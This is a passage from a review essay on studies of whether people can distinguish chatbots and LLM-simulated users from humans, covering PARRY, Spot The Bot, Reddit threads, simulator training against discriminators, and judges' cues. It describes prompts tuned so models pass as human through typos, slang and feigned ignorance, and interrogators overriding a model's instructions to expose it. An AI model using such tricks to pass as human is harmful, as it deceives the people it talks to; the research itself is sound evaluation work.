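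The psychiatrists had noticed that something was wrong, though. When they rated the transcripts for bizarreness, they gave the random program an average of 4.89 and the patients 2.38. They also rated the program significantly higher for thought disorder and for failing to understand language. Presumably many of them attributed the oddities to illness. PARRY's diagnosis excused its bad answers, much as Eugene Goostman's age and nationality would excuse his four decades later.

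Colby and Hilf concluded that asking which patient was the machine was too crude a test, and that they learned more about what to improve from ratings. They had also admitted in 1972 that PARRY would fail if people who knew both psychiatry and computing could conduct the interviews themselves.

### How long a chatbot lasts

In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) expected readers to recognise every chatbot eventually, so they measured how long it took. They let chatbots talk to one another, which is cheaper than recruiting people to chat with them, and mixed these conversations with real ones between two people. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each speaker "human", "bot" or "unsure".

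The workers saw only the beginning of each conversation. In two of the three collections of dialogue, they saw the first two, three or five exchanges, where an exchange is one message from each speaker. In the third, where conversations were shorter, they saw the first one, two or three. Different workers judged the different lengths, so nobody saw the same conversation twice. Deriu and colleagues had first tried letting workers say when they felt sure, but the workers behaved too erratically for this to be practical.

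To turn the labels into a measure of time, Deriu and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. Suppose T is the number of exchanges it takes a reader to recognise a bot. The survival function is

S(k) = the probability that T is greater than k

If a reader answers "bot" after five exchanges, T is at most 5, but the suspicion could have arisen at any of the five. If the reader answers "human" or "unsure", T is more than 5. If readers identified a bot in 20% of the two-exchange excerpts and 50% of the five-exchange ones, S(2) would be 80% and S(5) would be 50%.

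A chatbot called Blender lasted longest in both collections that included it. Bots whose answers made sense generally lasted longer, whereas readers could spot a deliberately undertrained model by its repetition and poor grammar. Readers still saw a difference between the best bot and real people. When one of the two readers of an excerpt called a real person human, the other agreed 84% of the time, compared with 65% for Blender and 29% for the undertrained model. These percentages partly reflect how often readers used the label, so they are a rough guide to how often each speaker passed as human.

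*Spot The Bot* can't show whether more text might mislead readers, because it uses a survival curve, which can only stay level or fall. Once a reader has recognised a bot, it counts as recognised from then on. If a bot seemed obviously artificial after two exchanges but quite human after five, the curve would be flat between those points. There was little reason to worry about this with the chatbots of 2020, but it matters for GPT-4.

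### The same conversations, judged twice

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues compared interrogators with readers of the same conversations. They drew 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's public Turing test, half with human witnesses and half with AIs, and showed them to 109 psychology students at UC San Diego. Each student read 50 transcripts for course credit, so about ten students judged each one.

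The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original interrogators. They judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time, compared with 58.2% for real people. The interrogators had judged that witness to be human in only 50.9% of these games. The students could still recognise a poor machine, identifying ELIZA correctly 85% of the time.

Rathi and colleagues later give the students' accuracy as 58.2%, when comparing them with GPT-4 as a judge of the same transcripts. They seem to have reported the human pass rate by mistake, because their abstract describes the readers as below chance, which fits 48.6% and not 58.2%. The arithmetic also supports the lower figure. Half of the witnesses were human, so an overall accuracy of 48.6% and a human pass rate of 58.2% imply that students recognised the AIs about 39% of the time. That is a plausible average across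 one AI they recognised 22% of the time, another they recognised 85% of the time, and several others.

Across all witnesses, the students couldn't tell people from machines. Their accuracy was 1.4 points below chance, but this is weak evidence that they did worse than guessing. Many of their roughly 5,450 verdicts concerned the same transcripts or came from the same student, so they carry less information than the same number of separate observations. The reversal is clear only for the best GPT-4 witness.

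The drop from 64.8% to 48.6% may not come entirely from reading instead of interrogating, because the two groups of judges also differed in other ways. The interrogators had found the public test on social media and chosen to play, while the students were working through a batch of transcripts for credit. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of reading from the effect of these differences. But they point out that the students did about as well as the interrogators with humans and with ELIZA, and did worse only with the language models. If the students had just been less attentive, one might expect them to do worse with humans and ELIZA too.

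That argument has some force, but even a bored reader would probably recognise ELIZA. Recognising a language model with a good persona prompt takes more attention, so boredom could produce the same pattern as the loss of control over the questions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people from one population to interrogate or to read. UC San Diego undergraduates were better interrogators than Prolific workers in the three-party test, so there is no general reason to think that students are bad at this.

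Practice seems to have helped slightly. The students' accuracy rose over the 50 transcripts, although nobody told them whether they were right. Many said they had changed what they looked for. How much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots made no significant difference.

### Group discussions side by side

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, asked whether people could recognise a whole discussion written by a language model. They took real Reddit posts and comments from December 2023 and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B replace the comments. Each replacement was about as long as the original and replied to the same post or comment. A new instance of the model wrote each one after reading the post and the artificial comments so far. The prompt told the models to behave like Reddit users but did not assign them particular characters.

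Participants saw the real and the artificial thread side by side, with the same invented usernames and profile pictures, and picked the real one. Bouleimen and colleagues suspected that people weren't always reading carefully, so after each choice they asked participants to write their own comment on the post, as if they were taking part. This was meant to give them some of the involvement that judges lack when they only read a conversation.

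The study collected 1,741 judgments from 251 people recruited through Prolific. After removing the attention checks and everyone who had failed them, the researchers analyzed 1,205 judgments from 203 people. Participants picked the real thread 61% of the time, so the models' win rate was 39%. Bouleimen and colleagues say this exceeds the 30% threshold for passing the Turing test, but that threshold comes from an old misreading of Turing's prediction. In a forced choice, 61% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.39, a modest but real ability to tell the threads apart.

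Participants were right significantly more often when GPT-4o had written the artificial thread (66% of the time, d′ about 0.58) than when Llama 3 70B had (56%, d′ about 0.21). Bouleimen and colleagues had predicted that GPT-4o's threads would be easier to identify. They suggest that Llama may have seen more social media during training, since Meta developed it, and that OpenAI had polished GPT-4o for use as a commercial assistant. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

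The paper describes 56% as barely better than chance. If about half of the judgments concerned Llama, the true figure probably lies between 52% and 60%, so readers were slightly better than chance at recognising its threads.

GPT-4o's results can be roughly compared with those from live tests. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, interrogators identified the human in 79% of games against GPT-4o, compared with 66% for the readers of Reddit threads. Both were forced choices, and neither set of prompts gave the model a persona. The gap is what one would expect if choosing the questions helps, but the tests differed in other ways. An interrogator can learn a good deal from a witness who is trying to seem human, whereas the Reddit users were just talking about food or films. A forum comment also gives a model fewer ways to go wrong than a hostile question does.

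The study's main improvement on earlier work is its use of real threads. Bouleimen and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers correctly identified forum discussions written by GPT-3, an older model, 59% of the time. The human comments in that experiment were written for it by paid crowdworkers. If crowdworkers write duller comments than real forum users, GPT-3's discussions were easier to mistake for human ones than they would have been alongside real threads.

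### Does more text help?

Rathi and colleagues found that the students were significantly less accurate on longer transcripts. They had expected the opposite, which was reasonable because every message is another chance for the machine to slip up.

They think this may be because interrogators in the public test, who could stop before the five minutes were over, did so once they felt sure. A short transcript would then often contain a giveaway, such as an answer no human would write, that would also help the reader. A long transcript would come from a witness the interrogator couldn't identify as human or machine.

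This is probably part of the answer. But if interrogators stopped when they had good evidence, they should also have been more accurate in short games, and Rathi and colleagues found no significant effect of length on their accuracy. However, each transcript had only one verdict from an interrogator, compared with about ten from students, so the study could easily have missed an effect among the interrogators.

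There is another possible reason. More evidence helps only a judge who interprets it correctly. Suppose that each message gives the reader an independent impression of humanness, and that the reader averages these impressions. The averaging reduces the random variation, so sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of messages:

d′ for n messages = √n · d′ for one message

A reader with a d′ of 0.2 for one message would be right in a forced choice 56% of the time after that message and 71% after 16. But if the reader has the wrong idea of how people write, d′ is negative. At −0.2 for one message, accuracy would fall from 44% to 29%, because each additional message makes the reader more confident of the wrong answer. The students' d′ for the best GPT-4 witness was negative, so longer transcripts may have made that witness more convincing. This can't explain why the students found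 longer transcripts harder to judge for witnesses they mostly judged correctly.

A better way to study length is to cut the same conversation at different points, so that the length doesn't depend on how convincing the witness was. Bouleimen and colleagues did this by showing participants the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments of a thread. They found no significant overall effect of length. Only threads of eight comments gave significantly better accuracy than a single comment, and at 16 comments accuracy was back near chance.

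They describe this as an inverted U, in which readers first benefit from more evidence and then tire or lose focus. They may be right, but I wouldn't rely on it. Five comparisons at the usual significance threshold have roughly a one in five chance of producing at least one false alarm, and with about 200 judgments per length, each accuracy is uncertain by around seven points either way. The data do count against a steep, steady improvement like the one in the calculation above. That isn't very surprising, because the comments in a thread are not independent pieces of evidence. A model that gets the tone of Reddit right in the first comment will probably get it right in the tenth. Reading two threads of 16 comments is also a fair amount of work, and readers paid a flat fee may have little incentive to do it carefully.

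All of these texts are short compared with many real uses of language models, such as sessions with a coding agent, which can run to dozens of turns. The longest excerpts in *Spot The Bot* had five exchanges. The interview with PARRY that Colby and Hilf printed has 14, the students' transcripts came from chats of at most five minutes, and the 16 comments in the longest Reddit threads could come from several speakers. Some faults appear only in longer conversations. A simulated person might contradict something from forty messages earlier, or be as patient after the tenth failed attempt to fix a bug as after the first. To notice, a reader would have to remember the earlier message, or find the patience suspicious, in a transcript that takes half an hour to read.

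## Can people tell a simulated user from a real user of an AI assistant?

Some of an AI assistant's mistakes appear only after several exchanges. It may forget a condition the user set at the start, or keep suggesting a fix the user has already tried. Developers can't find these mistakes by replaying old conversations, because if they change the assistant, its first reply may change, and then the user's recorded second message no longer fits. A person or a user simulator has to respond to the new version instead.

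Testing an unfinished assistant on real people is slow and expensive, and it can harm them. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, built a simulator to test Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. They look for failures such as ending a session just after a user has confided something painful, or not offering crisis resources when a user mentions suicide. It is clearly better to discover these failures with a simulated user. Simulators can also supply the many practice conversations developers need to train an assistant.

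This works only if the simulator resembles real users. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) describe the usual simulator, a general-purpose model with a standard prompt, as too cooperative, consistent and forthcoming. An assistant may do well with such users but badly with people who are vague, impatient or unwilling to share their details. Asking people to tell simulated users from real ones is one way to check for this problem.

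### How this differs from a Turing test

In a conversation with an assistant, the user asks most of the questions, and nobody is trying to find out whether the other is a machine. Someone who reads the conversation later sees the user's requests, corrections, follow-up questions and perhaps a sign-off.

Judges may have little text from the user to assess. In *LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024), four language models played users of a chatbot. The simulated users wrote about 68 tokens per message (a token is a word or part of one) and the chatbot replied with about 286, so the chatbot produced roughly four-fifths of the text. A record of work with a coding agent may also contain pages of program output. Chopra and colleagues told their judges to consider only the user's messages, as did Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) in *VISTA*.

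Unlike a witness in a Turing test, a simulated user also has to pursue a goal, object when an answer misses the point, and stop once it has reached the goal. Tamoyan and colleagues told their models to output a code word when they reached the goal, but sometimes the simulated user and the chatbot kept thanking each other instead.

The real users' goals also varied between studies. Ash's users sought help with their own troubles, and the real customers in *VISTA* had their own problems with an online education platform. In *LLM Roleplay*, people worked on goals that the researchers had written. One was to imagine owning 20 chickens and work out how much feed to give them at the last meal of the day. The real users in Chopra and colleagues' study also carried out set tasks, taken from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that covers requests such as exchanges and address changes.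 Their judges were therefore comparing a person playing a customer with a model playing a customer. This makes the comparison tidy, but a person playing a customer may not get as annoyed about, say, the colour of a jacket as a real customer would.

### The blind comparisons

*LLM Roleplay* has one of the most careful designs. Twenty people each worked on ten goals with a chatbot, producing 200 real dialogues. Four models then simulated the users, each given the same goals and a description of the person's age group, gender, race, education and whether English was their native language. Another 20 people each read 40 pairs of dialogues and said which dialogue in each pair was artificial. Each pair had one real and one simulated dialogue with the same persona and goal.

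The table sets this study beside six others, including *PersonaForge*, which tests another user simulator with single judgments.

| Study | Judges | Items | Design | Result | Did real and simulated sessions share a task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamoyan and colleagues: four prompted models | 20 people | 800 pairs of dialogues | Pairs, with a "not sure" option | Simulation undetected in 33.75% of pairs (22.5% to 44%, depending on the model) | Yes, same persona and goal |
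| Zhu and colleagues: four versions of a trained simulator | 4 team members | 100 pairs per version | Forced choice | Judges right in 67%, 64%, 56% and 55% of pairs, from first version to last | Unclear |
| *SWE-Together*: simulated users of a coding agent | Annotators | 312 choices | Forced choice | Judges picked the simulation 46% of the time | Unclear |
| *TRACER*: general models and a trained simulator | Annotators | Pairs of dialogues | Forced choice | Judges right in over 98% of cases for general models, 49.5% for the trained simulator | Same user profile |
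| Chopra and colleagues: default simulator and one with evolved personas | 16 people, after quality checks | 87 conversations | Single judgments, with a "not sure" option | Called human: evolved personas 80.4%, real users 80.0%, default simulator 46.5% | Same retail benchmark |
| *PersonaForge*: simulated users | Human judges | Sessions | Single judgments | Called human: simulated 72%, real 75% | Unclear |
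| Lu and colleagues: three ways of giving a simulator information | 4 graduate students | 300 conversations, 75 of them real | Single judgments, with a "not sure" option | Best simulator called human 6.3% and 18.7% more often than the other two | Same assistant |

(An unrelated paper on how AI agents find the right tools is also called *TRACER*.)

The formulas for d′ let us compare single judgments with forced choices. The default simulator in Chopra and colleagues' study had a pass rate of 46.5%, against 80.0% for real users. This gives a d′ of about 0.93, so we would expect judges to pick the real user in about 74% of forced choices. The expected figure is almost exactly 50% for the evolved personas and about 53% for *PersonaForge*. These conversions are rough, particularly because Chopra and colleagues counted "not sure" as not human.

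On this common scale, judges were right between 49% and 55% of the time with the most convincing simulators. The less specialised simulators were easier to recognise, with judges right roughly 66% of the time in *LLM Roleplay* and over 98% of the time for the general models in *TRACER*.

Part of the difference comes from how answers were counted. Tamoyan and colleagues appear to have included "not sure" answers in their 33.75%, so it isn't a true win rate. If the unsure judges had been forced to choose, some would have chosen correctly, and accuracy would have been above 66%.

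The goals in *LLM Roleplay* probably also made the dialogues more alike. The researchers gave people and models the same written description of what to ask for, and people and models who copy from it will sound similar. The prompts also told the models to be brief and casual, and not to greet or thank the chatbot. The real dialogues all came from people with a master's degree or a doctorate, so the models had only a narrow group to imitate. None of this would help a general model imitate users who bring their own problems and describe them in their own words.

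Tamoyan and colleagues describe the simulated dialogues as highly indistinguishable from real ones. This is generous, because the simulated dialogues went undetected in an average of only 33.75% of pairs. The description fits Mixtral, the best of the four models, somewhat better, at 44%. When judges did identify a simulated dialogue, they also marked the message that gave it away, which for three of the four models was on average the second or third.

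*VISTA* compares three simulators that used the same language model, GPT-5.4, but got their information differently. One clicked through the website like a customer, another received account details from software tools, and a hybrid could do both. Judges called the hybrid human 6.3% more often than the website-only version and 18.7% more often than the tools-only version. These are probably percentage points, because 19 and 56 judgments out of 300 would give these figures. The study also included 75 conversations with real customers, which are needed to test whether people can tell simulated users from real ones, but Lu and colleagues mainly discuss how the three simulators differ.

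Lu and colleagues also asked two graduate students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 3, how human the simulated users seemed. For the education platform, the hybrid averaged 2.26, the website-only version 2.18 and the tools-only version 2.10. The raters scored no real customers, so these averages have no human baseline. *UXSim* also reports ratings of simulators but not of real sessions.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* isn't in the table because its 360 participants judged single replies, not whole sessions. People who mistake a simulator for a real user in one reply could still recognize it over a whole session, for example because it never seems to lose interest.

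### What made simulated users harder to spot

The largest change in the table comes from *TRACER*, where judges recognised general models almost every time and the trained simulator about half the time. Training matters so much partly because developers have worked hard to make general models good assistants. These models are polite and thorough, and they organise their thoughts before writing. Users can get help without these qualities, and many don't display them.

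Zhu and colleagues saw the same problem in mental health conversations. Before training on real users' messages, the models they tried rarely got angry or disagreed with the chatbot, and they too readily agreed with its suggestions and committed to healthy changes. The training brought these behaviours much closer to their real frequencies. But the human judges saw only simulators that had already had this training, so the study's 67% is a baseline for the later rounds and can't be used to measure how much the training helped.

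Researchers can also change the simulated users without retraining the model. Chopra and colleagues added a long persona instruction to the simulator's prompt and searched automatically for instructions that worked. They began with a program that writes personas from a list of behaviours: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. In each round, the program wrote several personas for a task, and the simulator acted them out in conversations with a customer-service agent. An automatic score then measured how human the conversations looked and how well the personas as a group covered the variety of real users. A language model read the scores and some excerpts, then edited the program for the next round.

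The search moved from general traits to practical instructions for taking part in a chat. Some of the resulting prompts included instructions to leave the order number out of the opening message, supply only one requested detail at a time, or write in lowercase and shorthand. One persona was an anxious commuter on a crowded underground train who opened with "hey", "wait" and a complaint about the noise, then gave his name but not his email address. The default simulator had no such reasons to withhold information.

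Withholding information isn't enough to make a simulated user seem human. The anxious commuter and an impatient executive had the same five behaviours switched on for the same task, yet the classifier scored their human-likeness at 0.84 and 0.04 out of 1. Each score comes from a single conversation, so this is only weak evidence that giving a simulator a list of human failings can just as easily produce a caricature as a believable person. The human judges saw only the default simulator and the full evolved personas, so we can't tell from their verdicts how much was due to brevity, gradual disclosure, typos or a bad mood.

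*LLM Roleplay* offers weak evidence that shorter messages make simulated users harder to recognise. Mixtral, the model that judges found hardest to recognise, also wrote the shortest messages, averaging about 51 tokens. The other three models averaged 68 to 78 tokens. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in much more than length. Vicuna, which judges recognised most often, frequently continued past its own message and wrote the chatbot's answer. The researchers kept only the first quoted message in such cases, but a model that often makes this mistake may also have written odd questions.

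*VISTA* makes differences in disclosure easier to interpret because its simulators shared a language model. In one of its examples, a shopping assistant asks for an order number. The hybrid simulator gives only the number. The website-only simulator has to log in and search several account pages to find it, then volunteers other account details as well. People do overshare, but they seldom list what is on their account page. Lu and colleagues think the tools-only simulator had the opposite problem, because it could retrieve account details reliably but couldn't see the page the customer was supposed to be looking at.

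A simulated user also needs personal facts and has to stay consistent with them. Zhu and colleagues gave their simulator up to 15,000 tokens of background about a real user, including the user's profile, summaries of earlier sessions, messages from recent ones, and a summary of the real session that the simulator was about to recreate. Someone who has discussed a divorce with a chatbot for weeks is unlikely to introduce the subject from the beginning each time, and with this background the simulator could avoid doing so too. However, the human tests don't isolate the effect of memory, because every version the judges saw had the same kind of background.

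### Training a simulator against a detector

Once a simulator writes roughly like real users, more training examples may stop helping. Zhu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to predict real users' next messages, using 10,000, 40,000 or 160,000 sessions. The model's phrasing was more varied with 40,000 sessions than with 10,000, but the variety fell again with 160,000 because the model produced common expressions at the expense of rare ones. On average, 87% of the two-word sequences in a real session were distinct, compared with 73% for the model trained on 160,000 sessions.

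They addressed this with rounds of adversarial training, in which one model learns to produce convincing sessions and another, the discriminator, learns to detect them.

1. The simulator held conversations with a chatbot, based on the backgrounds of real users.

2. The researchers trained a new discriminator on equal numbers of real and simulated sessions. After every user message, it estimated the probability p that the session was real, using only what had been written so far.

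3. They gave each simulated message a reward according to how it changed that estimate:

reward = log(p after / (1 − p after)) − log(p before / (1 − p before))

Suppose the discriminator estimates a 50% chance that a session is real, and the next message lowers that to 20%. The log-odds fall from 0 to −1.39, so the message gets a reward of −1.39. If another message lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, its reward is −0.81. The rewards therefore show which messages made the session look fake, which a single score for the whole session would not.

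4. For the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator wrote eight alternatives. The researchers paired the alternative that had the highest reward with a rejected message. They kept the pair only if the chosen message made the session look more real and the rejected one made it look less real.

5. They trained the simulator on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the chosen message more probable relative to the rejected one. For each pair, the method tries to reduce

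loss = −log σ(β × (log(new/old probability of chosen) − log(new/old probability of rejected)))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β controls how strongly changes in the probabilities affect the loss, and "old" refers to the simulator from the previous round. Zhu and colleagues set β to 1. Before training, the new and old probabilities are the same, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen message and halves that of the rejected one, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

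6. The improved simulator produced new sessions, and the next round began with a new discriminator.

The new discriminator is important because a simulator that trains for long against a fixed one may learn to exploit its blind spots, for example by putting a particular typo in every message if that always raises the score. Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent this by collecting a limited set of pairs, training on them once and then replacing the discriminator. Each round took about 2.5 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 55 hours for the initial training.

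After three rounds, the share of different two-word sequences had risen from 73% to 84%, close to the 87% in real sessions. Human judges' accuracy fell from 67% to 64% after the first round, 56% after the second and 55% after the third. This fall is encouraging, but with 100 pairs per version, it could be partly luck.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* also bases its reward on a Turing-style test. Rewarding a simulator for seeming real has an advantage over rewarding it for completing the task, because the easiest way for a user to make an assistant succeed is to accept whatever it offers. Zhu and colleagues point out that training an earlier simulator with task success as its reward favored more compliant behavior.

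### Reasons for caution

Simulator developers run most of these tests themselves. Judges usually aren't told which sessions are simulated, but the developers choose the real sessions, write the instructions, set the time limit and decide when the simulator is ready for testing. An outside group might make choices less favourable to the simulator.

Chopra and colleagues' instructions show how much such choices can matter. They told judges that people may write casually and be vague, emotional or inconsistent, whereas bots may be too cooperative, formal, repetitive or polished. The evolved personas made simulated users vaguer, more casual, more emotional and less cooperative, so judges who followed the instructions would look for qualities that the search had added. Judges applied the same standard to real users, who passed 80.0% of the time, compared with 80.4% for simulated users with evolved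 personas. This match shows that the evolved personas had these qualities in a convincing amount, but judges might have noticed other differences without the instructions. The instructions may also have lowered the default simulator's pass rate by describing its faults in advance.

The samples are also small. If the 87 conversations were split about evenly, about 29 came from each kind of user. That was enough to separate the default simulator from the evolved personas, but a ten-point difference between the evolved personas and real users could easily have gone undetected. The studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues each had four people judge the sessions, so one very good or very bad judge can shift the result noticeably.

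Zhu and colleagues used members of their own team as judges, which made the test harder for the simulator in one respect. The judges already knew the simulators' typical behavior from working with them, and they learned the right answer after every pair, so they could improve during the test. An accuracy of 55% from these judges therefore reflects better on the simulator than the same figure from people who had never seen a simulated user.

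However, the judges had only two minutes to compare two sessions. In the middle half of Ash's real sessions, the user wrote between 326 and 846 words. Two sessions at the lower end would contain about 650 words from the users alone, and a typical adult reads about 480 words in two minutes. If the judged sessions were of ordinary length, the judges must have skimmed most of them. Skimming pulls accuracy towards 50% and hides the faults that a reader finds by comparing early messages with late ones. It is also unclear whether both sessions in a pair dealt with the same problem. If one was about insomnia and the other about a quarrel at work, the judges would have had to separate differences in subject from signs of simulation.

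A more basic concern is that the training and the test may reward the same thing. Zhu and colleagues trained their simulator to make individual sessions pass as real to a discriminator, then asked people to judge individual sessions. The simulator couldn't have fooled those people just by exploiting the discriminator's weaknesses. But some real users write messages that look strange, and a simulator that avoids anything suspicious may learn to leave those users out. Each session could then pass even though a thousand of them together would contain far too many ordinary users, and a judge who reads only one or two at a time couldn't notice this.

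Chopra and colleagues recognised this risk and made variety part of their score. They measured the distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, and from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, using 19 features such as message length and how often the user objects. The first distance grows when the simulator leaves out some kinds of real user, and the second grows when it produces kinds that don't exist. Their human judges, however, saw only one conversation at a time.

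### Short sessions and long ones

The simulated dialogues in *LLM Roleplay* averaged 5.3 exchanges, ranging from 2.6 for Llama-2 to 7.6 for GPT-4. When judges recognised a GPT-4 dialogue as simulated, they pointed to a later message as the giveaway than for the other models, on average message 3.7. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest this is probably because GPT-4 wrote more messages.

Ash's sessions were longer, and some had at least 25 user messages. All four of Zhu and colleagues' discriminators became more accurate as a session went on, which suggests longer sessions contain more evidence. Their human judges may not have had time to find it.

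Programming sessions, like those in *SWE-Together*, are the most natural place to look for much longer interactions. But as far as is known, none of these studies asked people to judge sessions of a hundred turns or more, or measured how their accuracy changes as the same session gets longer. Someone who uses a simulator to test an assistant over a whole working day therefore relies on evidence from much shorter conversations.

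## Which cues do judges use, and which of them work?

Judges can be wrong about what swayed them, and the cues that do sway them may not distinguish people from machines. For example, an interrogator who has decided that a witness is human may explain that "they had a typo". The typo may have swayed the interrogator, or the interrogator may have decided on other grounds and mentioned the typo afterwards. Even if it did sway the interrogator, it is a useful cue only if people make more typos than the machine does.

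Researchers ask judges which cues they used. They can find the cues that actually drive verdicts by checking which features of a text predict the judges' choices, and the cues that work by checking which features predict who wrote it. In most Turing tests, researchers have only collected the stated reasons and counted how often each went with a correct verdict.

### What interrogators ask, and the reasons they give

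In the three-party test, Jones and Bergen sorted every game by what the interrogator did, and a game could fall into several categories. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% and tested whether the witness knew about things like the weather or the game's interface in 13%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined interrogators who would ask about arithmetic, chess and poetry.

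Interrogators showed the same priorities when they explained their verdicts. Of the reasons they gave, 27% concerned linguistic style and 23% concerned the dynamics of the conversation, such as a witness repeatedly avoiding questions. Many interrogators said only that they could tell.

| | Public test, 2023 | Two-party test, 2024 | Three-party test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 27% | 36% | 61% |
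| Knowledge and reasoning questions | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Reasons about linguistic style | 35% | 43% | 27% |
| Strategies with high accuracy | Another language, humour, human experiences | Accusing the witness, logic and maths, human experiences | Odd remarks, attempts to override the model's instructions |
| Strategies with low accuracy | Opinions, daily activities, weather | – | Weather, human experiences |

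Players of "Human or Not?" looked for similar signs. Jannai and colleagues describe players who took typos and slang as signs of a human and great politeness as a sign of a bot. These players also asked personal questions or brought up the news.

The percentages depend a good deal on who did the labelling, so small differences between the columns mean little. For the two-party test, two people labelled the same 100 games so that Jones and Bergen could measure their agreement. On average, about two-thirds of one person's strategy labels matched the other's, but only about half of the labels for reasons did.

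### Strategies that went with correct verdicts

Interrogators in the three-party test were right most often when they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words, or told the witness to disregard its instructions. Few interrogators did either. Of the reasons they gave for their verdicts, the most accurate were how a witness handled questions (one interrogator complained that a witness always asked a question back) and what a witness didn't know. A language model has been trained on far more facts than any one person has learned, so not knowing something is a fairly good sign that a witness is human, unless the model has been instructed to feign ignorance, as it was in the prompt for the two-party test.

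Asking about human experiences was among the better strategies in the public test. It also worked well in the two-party test, where interrogators who did it were right 75% of the time, compared with about 60% over all games. In the three-party test it was among the worst strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily describe being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because their training data contain so much writing about such things. That explains the three-party result but not the earlier ones, since GPT-4 was also trained on a lot of this writing. The later models may have been better at using it, or the earlier results may have been partly luck.

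Interrogators in the two-party test were right 78% of the time when they asked about logic or maths, but this could be luck because the sample is small. Only 13% of the roughly 400 games contained any question about knowledge or reasoning, so the 78% comes from at most about 52 games and is uncertain by at least 11 percentage points either way.

Even a precise correlation wouldn't show that the strategy caused the success. Questions about logic could be useless and still look useful in the pooled results of the three-party test, because the undergraduates asked more of them than the Prolific workers did and were right in 61% of their games against 47%. The same thing can happen within one group. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that somebody who thinks of overriding a model's instructions may well notice other things that most people miss. Self-reported knowledge of language models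 did not predict accuracy, though, so if these interrogators had a special skill, the survey didn't detect it.

The witness also influences the interrogator's strategy. In the two-party test, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but people usually accuse a witness because they have already noticed something. Interrogators' odd remarks could have a similar explanation, since ELIZA's irrelevant answers may provoke people into typing nonsense, and ELIZA is easy to recognise anyway.

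Overriding the instructions could plausibly work, because a person has no hidden instructions to abandon, while a model may drop its persona or respond to the attempt more smoothly than a puzzled student would. In their discussion, Jones and Bergen call such attempts consistently more effective and propose teaching them, which is a stronger claim than their own caveat allows. Researchers could test the claim with a simple experiment that assigns strategies to interrogators at random and compares their accuracy, as Jones and Bergen had already proposed in 2024. If the strategy did work, developers could train models to resist it, so it might not work for long.

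### How a cue loses its value

The value of a cue depends on how often people and machines show it:

odds of human after the cue = odds before × (share of people who show it ÷ share of machines that show it)

If 40% of people and 5% of machines use slang in a short chat, the ratio is 8, so a judge who began with even odds should be 89% sure that a witness who uses slang is human. If a persona prompt then raises the machines' rate to 60%, the ratio drops to two-thirds, and the chance that a witness who uses slang is human falls to 40%. A judge who still treats slang as a sign of a human will then do worse than chance on the witnesses who use it.

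Some of the rules were never reliable. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions for job, dating and hospitality profiles. They couldn't tell which ones a language model had written. They tended to treat first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although these cues were not reliable. The researchers then used the participants' rules to select machine-written profiles that people found more human than the real ones. The study tested profiles rather than conversations, but a persona prompt has much the same effect in a chat.

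Typos are a cue that a machine can easily imitate. In small experiments within the public test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* compares prompts that differed only in how many spelling and grammar errors they asked for. The pass rate for one prompt was 35% with few errors and 50% with some. For another, it rose from 2 of 16 games with some errors to 39% of 90 games with many. For a third, it hardly changed, at 20% with no errors and 24% with a few. The effect depends on the rest of the character, since a typo probably isn't very persuasive from a witness who otherwise writes formally.

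Informality had started to mislead judges by then. Interrogators in the public test often cited slang or abbreviations when they judged an AI to be human, but rarely when the witness really was human. A plausible life story was more useful, because interrogators cited it for human witnesses but not for AI ones.

People do notice when a cue stops working. Rathi and colleagues report that their displaced judges switched from looking for formality to looking for forced slang. The new cue is probably somewhat better, but it also leads judges to mistake real people for AIs, because many people overdo slang, especially when they are trying to prove something. In the two-party test, interrogators who called a witness an AI most often said that it seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. They gave these reasons about real people as well as about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

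Jones and Bergen's prompt instructed GPT-4 not to overuse slang or spelling errors, especially at the start of the conversation, to avoid dated expressions such as "chilling", and to take some time to warm up to a stranger. The model was also supposed to make an educated guess about the weather and to say that it didn't recognise any language it wasn't supposed to know. Speaking another language had been one of the judges' most successful strategies in the public test. Jones and Bergen developed the prompt by reading transcripts and verdicts from earlier games, so they could turn each cue that had exposed the model into an instruction for the next version.

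Timing also stopped being a useful cue once the software delayed the machines' replies. One interrogator was completely certain that GPT-4 was human because it had taken a while to look up Addis Ababa. Another, mentioned above, was just as certain that a slow human was an AI. In the public test, interrogators cited slow replies as a sign of humanity about as often for machines as for people.

Judges compare a witness with their idea of an AI as well as their idea of a person. Some interrogators in the three-party test chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or seemed too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that a machine can beat a real person by behaving as interrogators expect people to and not as they expect AI to. That would explain how GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73% of its games. It also implies that the result could change fairly quickly once people expect machines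 to be shy and use slang.

### Is the difference missing, or do people miss it?

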